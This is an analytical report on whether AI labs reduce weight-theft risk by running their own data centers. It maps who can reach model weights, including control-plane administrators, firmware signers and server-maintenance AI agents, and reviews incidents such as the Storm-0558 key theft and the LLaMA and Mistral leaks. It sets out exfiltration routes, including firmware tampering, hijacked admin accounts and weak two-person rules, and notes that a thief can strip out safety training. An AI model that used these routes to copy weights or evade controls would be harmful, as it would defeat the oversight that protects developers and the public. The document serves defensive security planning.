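# Fewer Trusted Parties as a Reason for AI Labs to Run Their Own Compute Sites

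## The argument and the background it needs

AI labs need very large numbers of specialized chips to train their models and run them for customers, and they often rent those chips from a provider, a company that operates the machines for them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main suppliers of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Renting puts a lab's most valuable files on computers that other people maintain. Some people therefore argue that a lab should run its own sites, so that the provider's staff are no longer among those who could steal a model. The argument concerns theft by insiders and by outsiders who take over an insider's account.

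### Weights, and why nobody can take back a stolen copy

Model weights are numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The finished model is little more than a file of these numbers and a much shorter description of how they fit together, called the architecture. The research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing weights, put the size of a leading model in the terabytes. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

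Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which can perhaps be worked out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

Stealing a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can immediately make more copies. A lab can close a customer's account but can't reach a file on someone else's disks. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Writing in *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centers from states, adds that a thief can strip out the developer's pre-release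 safety training, and that the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what.

The defender's one physical advantage is that terabytes of data take time to move, which RAND expected to make copying easier to spot or block.

Copies of a model's weights exist in many places. During training, the weights are spread over the memory of many chips, and the software regularly saves snapshots to disk so that a crash does not wipe out the run. Finished models and old snapshots then stay in storage, often with backups. Serving the model creates more copies, because each group of chips that answers requests has to hold the whole model in memory. RAND's list of settings that need protection includes training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were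 still on researchers' laptops. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy.

### Who runs which layer of a site

A compute site has four layers that matter here, and the least familiar is the control plane, the software and accounts staff use to configure, update, monitor and repair the machines. It deserves the most attention because someone with a powerful control-plane account may reach thousands of machines without entering the building, while a technician reaches one rack at a time.

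| Layer | What belongs to it | Who runs it on rented machines | Who runs it at a lab-controlled site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building | Power, cooling, doors, guards | The provider or its landlord | The lab, a landlord or a contractor |
| Hardware | Servers, chips, storage, network equipment | The provider | The lab |
| Control plane | Tools and accounts for managing the machines | The provider | The lab |
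| Lab's own software | Training code, serving code, the lab's access rules | The lab | The lab |

The table shows who runs each layer, which may not be who owns it. Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) describes companies that own a whole site, companies that rent an empty building and fill it with their own machines, and companies that rent computing that someone else owns and operates. News reports may describe any of these as a company "building AI capacity". Who owns the building makes very little difference to the risk of theft. A site is lab-controlled if the lab's own people run the servers, the network and the management software, even if the lab leases the building and the chips. Hiring a contractor to run the control plane means the site is not lab-controlled, even if the lab owns everything in it.

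### Trusted parties, and two kinds of access

A trusted party is any person, organization or piece of software whose misconduct or compromise could expose the weights. "Trusted" means that the lab depends on the party, whether or not the lab has good reason to. The circle of trusted parties for one set of weights consists of the trusted parties for every copy.

A lab may have to trust people who have no permission to see its model weights. For example, a technician who replaces failed parts for a cloud company handles the machines running the model, though the lab never gave the technician permission to see the weights and the technician may not know whose model it is. The technician has capable access (physical or administrative reach) without authorized access (permission). A researcher at the lab may be in the opposite position, with permission to use the weights but only through software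 that never releases the file. A list of permissions would include the researcher and miss the technician. Security writers disagree on whether the technician counts as an "insider", so each use of the word needs to specify whose employees it covers.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Each additional trusted party adds to the risk that someone steals the weights.
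2. A provider adds many trusted parties.
3. Direct control of a site removes them.
4. Direct control also lets the lab set its own network isolation and its own vetting of staff.
5. So direct control lowers the risk of theft.

Premise 1 looks like arithmetic, and in part it is. Suppose that party *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of exposing the weights in a given year, through malice or because someone hijacks their account, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one exposure is then

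R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Adding a party can never lower R if the other parties' probabilities stay the same. But the number of parties can be a poor guide to R. With invented figures, a hundred people with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each produce an R of about 1 percent, which is lower than the risk from a single contractor with a badly protected account and a probability of 2 percent. Adding a party can also lower the other probabilities. A guard, a person who reviews access logs, or the second person in a two-person rule (which requires two authorized people for a sensitive action) is another trusted party, but makes the others less dangerous. RAND recommends more guards and larger security teams as the threat grows. Premise 1 can therefore be safely assumed only for parties who have access and don't check anyone else.

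Premise 2 is a factual claim about providers, and checking it means listing everyone who can access the weights on rented machines. Checking premise 3 means removing from that list only the parties who would lose access if the lab ran its own site. Premise 4 concerns isolation and vetting, and checking it means asking, for each, whether the lab would gain an option it lacked as a tenant.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. A lab that runs its own site must employ people to do the work the provider's staff did, and those people must be counted too. Whether running its own site "lowers" the total also depends on the alternative. If a tenant can use technical means to keep the provider's staff away from the weights, the lab can stop having to trust those staff without running its own site. Comparing the arrangements numerically therefore tests both premise 1 and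 the conclusion.

### Where the argument comes from

RAND's 2024 report supplied much of the vocabulary, including a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, and SL2 professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 extends to the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time and expected labs to need the national security community's help to reach it. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some lagged well behind.

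Two of RAND's recommendations directly support the argument. At SL2, it recommended that labs centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, since many other controls depend on that. At SL3, it recommended reducing the number of people with authorized access. The experts disagreed about how far to reduce it. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. To ease the trade-off, RAND suggested letting people work with the weights through restricted interfaces that make copying hard.

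This advice is about authorized access. The case for lab-run sites extends it to technicians and administrators who could get access without permission. That is reasonable, since RAND lists vendors and outside services among the routes to stolen weights. But RAND did not conclude that labs should leave the cloud. None of its five benchmark summaries includes a lab-run data center. At SL1, RAND recommends a cloud provider's data center for physical security and notes that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud companies. At SL3, it asks that supply chain security match the lab's own, which a lab could achieve by holding its provider to a higher standard.

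In 2024, a more alarmed version of the case also circulated among people who expected AI to decide the competition between the United States and China. They called on labs to train and serve models in data centers that had no outside connection, were protected like military bases, and were run by staff with security clearances. A lab-run site might meet those requirements, as might a government facility or a cloud provider's dedicated site, but ordinary shared cloud regions do not. Supporters of these measures thought that labs could not manage them without the state.

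The argument rests most directly on the observation that a lab can protect its weights no better than the companies whose machines hold them. However carefully a lab screens its own researchers, a provider that can read its servers' memory can read the weights stored there. This limit applies only if the provider can read that memory, which confidential computing aims to prevent by using hardware that shields data from the machine's operator during processing. A lab that moves to its own site is still limited, but by its own skill at running data centers, and a young company may be worse at this than an experienced cloud company.

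### What labs give as their reasons

Anthropic's public reasons for having its own sites are mostly about cost and capacity. In November 2025, it announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a specialist in AI computing (Anthropic, 2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as the first major build-out the lab had taken on directly instead of through cloud partners. Anthropic cited efficiency for its own workloads, growing customer demand, the speed at which Fluidstack could deliver power, and American competitiveness, but did not mention the security of model weights.

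The pattern continued in August 2026, when Anthropic and two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC, set up a company to develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. In the joint release, Macquarie (2026) said the company's purpose was to meet Anthropic's growing capacity needs. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, interpreted the deal as mainly a financing structure and secondarily a building program.

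Anthropic came closer to the argument in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing. Forlini reports that the prospectus described the company's cloud suppliers as competitors that might put their own computing needs first and might "gain insight" into how Anthropic runs its business and how much computing it requires. Anthropic presented its own data centers as a way to depend less on these rivals and to save money over the long term. The concern about insight is about what a provider can observe, but it relates to business information. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) highlights another motive in the same filing, a persistent shortage of computing. Customers wanted more than the company had, and it had underestimated its needs before.

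Jack Gold of J. Gold Associates, an outside analyst, came nearest to making this argument in Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* He attributed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's building plans first to control over costs, availability and customization, and added that the labs were keeping their model development confidential. This is one analyst's reading of two companies, and keeping development confidential involves much more than preventing the theft of weights.

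Labs' public silence on the point is weak evidence about their private motives. RAND observed that labs hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and a company might well prefer not to announce that it distrusts the staff of suppliers it still uses. The stated reasons matter more for how they affect a site's design. A lab that wants cheap capacity quickly has little reason to run the machines itself day to day, and Forlini reports that outside partners will manage the data centers in Anthropic's new arrangement on an ongoing basis.

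## Listing everyone who can reach the weights on rented machines

A provider may add thousands of trusted parties or very few, depending on how it runs its machines and what it lets its staff do. To find out, a lab has to list these parties by job rather than by name, because people come and go and a provider is unlikely to share its staff records. For each job, the lab records what the holder can reach, whether they can reach it alone, and what trace the access leaves.

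### The procedure

The lab first lists every place that holds the weights in readable form, from chip memory to backups. For each encrypted copy, it also lists who holds the key, because anyone who can get both the file and the key can read the weights.

For each copy, the lab asks who could read it with the tools of their job, and includes people who have no permission to do so. Then it asks who could give that access to themselves or to someone else. An administrator who creates accounts belongs on the list for this reason, as does a manager who can order the administrator to create one. The lab asks the same question about each new entry and stops when a round adds nobody. Written as sets, if A₀ contains everyone who can read a copy directly, and G(A) everyone who can grant the access that members of A have, then

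Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ G(Aₖ),

and the list is complete once Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ. The phrase "with the tools of their job" matters, because without it every burglar and hacker would qualify. Burglars and hackers are attackers, and they enter the analysis through the badges and accounts they might steal.

A two-person rule prevents someone from acting alone only if neither person can waive it. An administrator who can switch off the approval step and then proceed can act alone, even if the written procedure requires two people. Two technicians who report to the same manager are also a weaker check on that manager than on each other.

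A log helps only if the person whose actions it records can't edit it and somebody else reads it. On rented machines, the provider usually keeps the logs of its own staff's actions, so the lab depends on the provider to share them honestly. Even a lab's monitoring of its own staff can have gaps. Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

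### Where the management software sits

A map of the site helps the lab avoid missing anyone. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide the computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the servers and chips that train and run models.
- The data storage zone contains datasets and saved models.
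- The access zone connects the site to the outside. It checks users and administrators, passes customers' requests to the model, and moves large files in and out.
- The management zone contains the tools for configuring servers, storage and networks, managing accounts, scheduling jobs and watching for intruders.

The people who can reach the weights include the administrators of the management zone, which holds most of the control plane. They decide what software the other zones run and who may log in, so they can reach a copy of the weights even if they never handle one in their work. A quick list might leave them out and include only the people who work on the machines in the computing and storage zones, where weights normally sit.

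The management zone also connects to the server's baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that lets staff monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. It has its own network and works independently of the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can change startup settings, control how the server boots, and install firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. A person who controls these processors can therefore alter a machine underneath the lab's software without using a lab account. Malicious firmware can survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. The draft ranks threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centers.

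Whoever writes and signs firmware belongs on the list as a trusted party, even if that person works for a hardware manufacturer and has never visited the site.

Other entries also come from the draft, which treats AI agents as insiders because they act autonomously. A software agent that repairs servers with administrator rights therefore gets its own row. Training one model across several data centers adds the people who run the links between them. Sharing machines with other customers adds the software that keeps customers apart. Those customers are potential attackers, and the lab relies on the software, and on the provider's staff who maintain it, to keep them out. If the software fails to clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may find some of the previous customer's data.

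The zones exclude the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the personnel, which Guo and Tomlinson leave to separate work. A lab that used only their map would miss the guards, and perhaps the landlord, so it has to add the building layer itself.

### The list for an ordinary rented site

The table below assumes that the site's operator can read the servers' memory. Confidential computing, if it works as intended, would change several rows. The entries are typical arrangements, and a lab should replace them with its provider's actual answers.

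| Role | Where the role works | What the holder can reach | Alone? | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard | Building | Rooms and locked cages, with no login to the machines | Can let someone in alone, but needs technical help to get data | Door records, cameras |
| Technician | Computing and storage zones | Individual servers, disks and the parts taken out of them | Often, one rack at a time | Repair tickets, badge records, server downtime |
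| Network engineer | Connections between all zones | Data moving between machines, and the rules on what may leave | Often, for a single change | Configuration history, traffic records |
| Control-plane administrator | Management zone | Thousands of servers, plus the accounts and rules that protect them | Yes, unless someone else must approve and the administrator can't waive this | Command and account logs, which the administrator may be able to edit |
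| Support engineer | Management zone, with temporary access | A customer's machines while there is a fault | Usually only after a ticket or an approval | Ticket and session record |
| Firmware signer | Provider or manufacturer, often far from the site | Every machine that accepts the signed update | No, someone must also distribute the update | Signing record and version number |
| AI agent that maintains servers | Management zone | Whatever its account can reach | Yes, if no human approves its actions | Action log |
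| Executive able to override rules | Company management | Everyone who takes orders from the executive | No, staff must carry out the order | An exception form, or only a conversation |

The full list should also include the lab's own researchers and administrators. The table leaves them out because the lab would have to trust them whether it rented machines or ran its own site.

People far from the server can pose a greater risk than people near it, since a firmware signer in another country can affect far more machines than the guard or the technician. Still, the technician often has an excuse to open a server, because hardware at large AI sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. An unusual visit might therefore attract little attention.

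A guard who can't use a server and a technician who can't enter a locked cage may be able to do both together, so the lab should look at pairs of rows as well as single ones. One role can also have several employers. The landlord may hire the guards, a manufacturer may send its own repair staff, and the provider may hire a contractor for night shifts. Each employer gets its own row because each screens its people differently.

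Finally, the lab writes a headcount beside each row, or a range if the provider won't give a figure. The count should include everyone who can request access as well as those who have it permanently. On-call systems often give access for only a few hours at a time, so counting only the people who have access at a given moment would leave out most of those who could have it within a day.

### How a definition changed the count at Anthropic

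The length of the list can depend heavily on what one word means, as a dispute over Anthropic's security promises showed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out which safeguards the lab would apply as its models became more capable. Under the policy's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it named included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees.

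A footnote to "internal employees" narrowed Anthropic's promise. The lab promised robust controls against basic insiders, defined as those without persistent or time-limited "access to systems that process model weights". The promise did not cover insiders working for a state or "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who had persistent access to those systems or could request time-limited access. "Sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends entirely on access, not skill.

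The exclusion dated from May 14, 2025. Before then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Its reason, according to the policy's changelog, was that the weapons risk the standard addressed came from many people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic thought the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much.

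In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He reasoned that because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions, copies of its weights were probably in many of their ordinary data centers. A senior executive at one of these companies could, he argued, give a corporate espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those of its own suppliers. Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

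Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the May change put this threat outside the policy's scope. He thought "insider" naturally covered people at partner companies, and cited the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka objected that this reading of the policy's footnote would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and other readers had expected 50 to 100.

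Karnofsky answered that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition. He did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that hardly anyone at a provider would have authorized access, and that the footnote was about access to the *systems*. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently. He counted partner employees with physical access but no authorization among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop, and his impression was that Anthropic could stop them.

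By the end of the exchange there were three possible readings, and they treat an ordinary technician at a cloud company differently.

| Who is a "sophisticated insider" | Is the provider's technician exempt from the promise? | Size of the exempt group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | Yes | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate |
| Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | No | 50 to 100, as Habryka and others expected |
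| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to the weights | No | No figure, but mostly Anthropic staff according to Karnofsky |

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also responded that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the clouds, without exception. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concerns in the post.

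Habryka's best evidence comes from the text. The footnote's exclusion depended on access to systems, which a technician may well have, and Anthropic justified it by the small number of employees involved. That justification would fail if the exempt group included a couple of thousand people at other companies. His headcounts are much weaker evidence. He gave no breakdown by role or site, and later in the same thread he put the number of people with both the opportunity and the motive in the hundreds, or possibly only the tens. He also did not demonstrate that a team could get the weights out of a running server, relying instead on conversations with security specialists and on a paper in which Anthropic described what data centers would need to protect models during use. He believed most of those measures were not yet standard practice. Another commenter disagreed, pointing to Amazon servers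 designed to keep Amazon's own staff out.

Karnofsky's claim about numbers is plausible, but it covers only authorized access. Premise 2 depends on how many provider employees have capable access, which his claim does not address. He also thought that people who could log in to the same machines without authorization would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he said he was not confident of this.

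Clinton's statement is good evidence that Anthropic meant to apply a single standard everywhere, but it isn't evidence about who that standard protects against, since any exemption, such as one for provider technicians, would also apply in every cloud.

According to another comment in the thread, criminal groups commonly break in by hijacking the account of someone who already has access. If a lab's security promise excludes everyone with access to the relevant systems, and that group is large, it is hard to see how the lab could still be highly protected against organized crime. Habryka and Karnofsky mostly discussed whether a provider's executives would steal a model, but the hijacked account of an honest administrator is probably the more common danger. That danger grows with the number of people who have access, however loyal they are.

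A lab making its own list does not have to settle the argument over whether the technician is an "insider." It can enter the technician under capable access and leave the authorized column blank.

### What current policies cover

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer on this point. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 and does not define "insider". Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers that a developer make the case for which attackers it can withstand.

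The closest thing to a rule about insiders is an industry-wide recommendation that, once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation on its own. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a cloud technician, who works for a supplier, counts as a contractor.

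In the same recommendation, Anthropic also says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google, whose executives appear in Habryka's scenario, develops frontier models as well as hosting Anthropic's, so such a regime could give Anthropic grounds to stop defending its weights against Google. No such regime exists, so a list made today should still include Google's executives.

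In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still used the old definition of sophisticated insiders, people with persistent or requestable access to systems that process weights, and again put them out of scope. In May 2025 the lab had argued that its models did not warrant protection against such people, but it now wrote that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The newer reason is franker, and more worrying for anyone who reads the exempt group broadly.

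The same report lists Anthropic's main controls on its weights, most of which apply to the lab's own people and accounts. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights, only devices managed by Anthropic can log in to the systems that contain them, and users of privileged accounts must confirm their identity again every hour. These measures would make a stolen Anthropic password much less useful, but they do not obviously restrain a provider's administrator, who gets in through the provider's tools. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the lab's perimeter, but it uses the cloud's own policy software, so its effectiveness depends on the people who run that software.

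OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't produce a count of provider staff either. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed security controls for highly capable models, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its targets by reference to RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind's position is unusual because its main provider is its parent company, and the technicians who maintain its machines mostly work for the same corporate group as its researchers.

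### Common errors

The lab should start the list from the machines, because its permission records leave out people who have only capable access. A lab that used only those records would conclude that renting adds almost no trusted parties, and would reject premise 2 without having tested it. Starting from the machines can still make the list too long if the lab includes everyone who works in the building, even people whose badges do not open the server rooms. The lab should therefore keep only the people for whom it can describe an actual route from their job to a copy of the weights.

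The provider's executives are easy to leave off the list because they have no reason to touch a server and may not even have an account on one, but they have authority over the people with access. Their orders can defeat a two-person rule, since both people may obey, and can stop an inquiry into an odd log entry. These executives also have a motive that a technician lacks, because the companies that rent machines to Anthropic compete with it. The lab's own chief executive belongs on the list too, because the lab's staff may obey similar orders.

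A list that is accurate for one site may also omit most of the people who can reach the weights. According to Anthropic's February report, its main models are available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, and each of those companies has many data centers. Guards and technicians are local, but control-plane administrators, firmware signers and executives may cover a provider's whole fleet, so the total may grow more slowly than the number of sites. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 300 people in company-wide roles and 50 local staff at each site. A model at one site has 350 trusted parties from that provider, and a model at twenty sites has 300 + 20 × 50 = 1,300. Moving the lab's work out of one of the twenty sites would take only 50 people off the list.

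## What direct control removes, and what stays

A person comes off the list of trusted parties only when their job no longer gives them any way to reach a copy of the weights. Leaving a site therefore removes only the people who could reach a copy there and nowhere else. That usually includes guards and technicians, but people in company-wide roles usually stay on the list until the last copy leaves the provider.

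Whoever takes over the provider's work also gets the access that came with it. So for each group the lab hopes to remove, it has to ask what access ends, what must replace the group's work, and who can still get in.

### The provider's on-site staff

At a rented site, the provider's technicians open racks, swap disks and attach diagnostic equipment to live machines. When a lab takes over the servers, those technicians lose their badges and their reason to be near the hardware. They also stop learning which machines hold which customer's model, information a thief would need.

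A lab that runs its own site needs its own technicians at all hours, spare parts, and a routine for handling failed parts. A new operator can easily neglect that routine. If it returns a broken server under warranty without wiping or removing the disks, the manufacturer may also receive snapshots of a model.

A lab that leases space controls the rooms that hold its servers, but often nothing else in the building. The landlord's guards, building contractors and the manufacturers' repair engineers can still get in.

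### The provider's administrators

A provider's administrators can create accounts, change network rules and copy a machine's storage. Under direct control, these powers pass to the lab's own administrators. The lab then has to build what the provider already had, including a login system, logs that administrators can't edit, and a rota of people to call at night.

A lab that runs its own site may still have to trust a cloud company's staff if it relies on that company for logins. Many companies sign their staff in through an identity service that a cloud company runs. If a lab does the same for its site's control plane, the cloud company's identity administrators may be able to issue themselves a valid login. The lab would then have to trust them, even if they had never touched its servers. The lab can avoid this by running the control plane's login service itself.

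In 2019, a former engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, stole the records of more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One, which kept its data on AWS. The engineer had left Amazon years before, according to The Chronicle's *Ex-Amazon Worker Convicted in Massive Capital One Hack*, so the theft is not an example of the danger from a provider's administrators. Prosecutors described a tool that scanned AWS for customers who had set up their accounts badly, which the engineer used to take data from more than 30 organizations, according to *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington.

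Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains how the breach worked. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let an outsider trick it into passing requests to an internal AWS service that hands out temporary credentials. The bank had also given the firewall far too many permissions, so those credentials opened the stored files. Neither the prosecutors nor Krebs's sources describe any secretly kept access from the engineer's old job, which some people had speculated the engineer was using.

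Knowledge from the job may still have helped. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, told Krebs on Security that running services on AWS takes specialized knowledge that is hard to learn. Johnson also thought Amazon could have made this kind of attack harder, as Google already had. Amazon replied that the cause was the firewall's configuration and "not the underlying infrastructure". Both could be right, since a customer can make a mistake that would have done no harm on a better-designed service.

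For a lab thinking of leaving the cloud, the case is more a warning than an encouragement. The decisive mistakes were in the layer that the customer runs, which a lab would still have to run at its own site. Rich Mogull, who has an interest in the matter because his firm helps companies secure their cloud systems, said it was easier to make a company secure in the cloud than in a physical data center. He added that companies moving to the cloud go through a risky period while their staff learn. A lab leaving the cloud should expect a similar period.

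### The provider's tooling

A provider's tooling includes the management agents on its servers (small programs that run commands from a central service), the systems that sign and distribute updates, and the channels through which engineers give remote support. Under direct control, the provider can no longer send commands to the machines through any of these. The lab has to write or buy replacements, and buying them adds the vendor to the parties it must trust. It also has to create and guard its own signing keys.

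Signing keys are worth the effort of protecting, as Microsoft's customers found out in 2023. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. Other systems check the signature and let the holder in, so anyone who steals the key can make a token in any user's name.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business email, but it did because of a flaw in how Microsoft's systems checked tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the key and the flaw together gave the group full access to essentially any mailbox on the service.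 The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing its consumer keys by hand but stopped that year after the work led to a major outage, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

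Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation, but had no answer when the Board finished its review in March 2024. Microsoft knows that the same group entered its corporate network in 2021 through an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought. The group had apparently compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the stolen key but has produced no specific evidence.

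The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department had paid for a more expensive license that included a log of mailbox access, and had written its own rule for spotting odd entries. British victims without the enhanced logs had trouble checking Microsoft's account of the theft. A lab that rents machines is in a similar position if the provider decides which logs the lab may see.

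The case is the best evidence that a provider's tooling can expose its customers even if every employee is honest. No customer could have protected or replaced the key. But the group stole email, which is tiny compared with terabytes of weights, and the Board did not look at whether a similar key could open the memory of a running server. The security company Wiz concluded that the key worked for many more kinds of application than Microsoft first reported, but that falls well short of showing that it could expose model weights.

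The case also doesn't show that a lab would look after its own keys any better. Other providers had better controls, so the case supports choosing a provider carefully as much as it supports leaving the cloud. A lab does gain one advantage from having its own key, since a thief who wants its weights has to target the lab specifically and can't get in through a wider attack.

Remote support exposes customers in a different way. In 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met the rule by having "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, enter the engineers' commands into the system.

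This is a weak form of two-person rule because the escort often couldn't understand what the engineer was doing. One contractor advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Erickson also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escort at least provided a recording and a witness.

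Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests. ProPublica documented the exposure but found no attack through it, and could not tell whether one had ever happened or whether other providers worked the same way.

The Defense Department is a far more powerful customer than any AI lab, but its former chief information officer, John Sherman, had not known that Microsoft used escorts to supervise engineers in China who worked on the department's systems. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan that ProPublica later obtained didn't mention engineers in China or any other foreign country. A lab that asks its provider for a list of roles may get one with similar gaps. Once the department knew, it could respond without leaving the cloud. ProPublica reported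 that in September 2025 the department banned vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by foreign engineers.

A lab running its own site would still have the problem that led Microsoft to use escorts. According to Erickson, only the people who worked on Microsoft's underlying cloud services knew how to repair them. Likewise, a lab whose network switches fail in some obscure way will call the manufacturer, and its own employee will watch an engineer who understands the equipment much better. Direct control lets the lab decide when the session starts and who watches, but it doesn't give that person the expertise to supervise the work well.

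### Leaks through people with permission

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights involved a provider. In one of them, in early 2023, Meta made the weights of its LLaMA model available to researchers it approved case by case. Someone then posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, the news site CyberScoop reported. Two US senators later complained that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal and that the full model was online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office.

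In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that resembled the work of Mistral, a French lab. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, chief executive Arthur Mensch confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark may help a lab work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't undo the leak.

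Meta and Mistral had both given their model weights to outsiders, so running their own compute sites would not have prevented the leaks. The leaks are also a poor guide to how weights kept under tight security might get out, because Meta was sharing its model widely and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its own "quite openly".

The evidence, including the cases from the cloud, supports the argument for labs running their own sites less than its advocates might expect. The provider-side evidence concerns email and maintenance, and none of the incidents began with a technician who had physical access to the servers. That evidence is strongest for signing systems and remote support, which are also the hardest things for a lab to replace. No theft of weights through a provider is known, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a thief leaves the original in place and neither the lab nor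 the provider would be eager to announce the loss.

### The subtraction at actual sites

Companies announce the spending and power capacity planned for new sites but rarely say who holds the administrator accounts, so it is hard to tell whether any of these sites removes a provider's staff from the group a lab has to trust.

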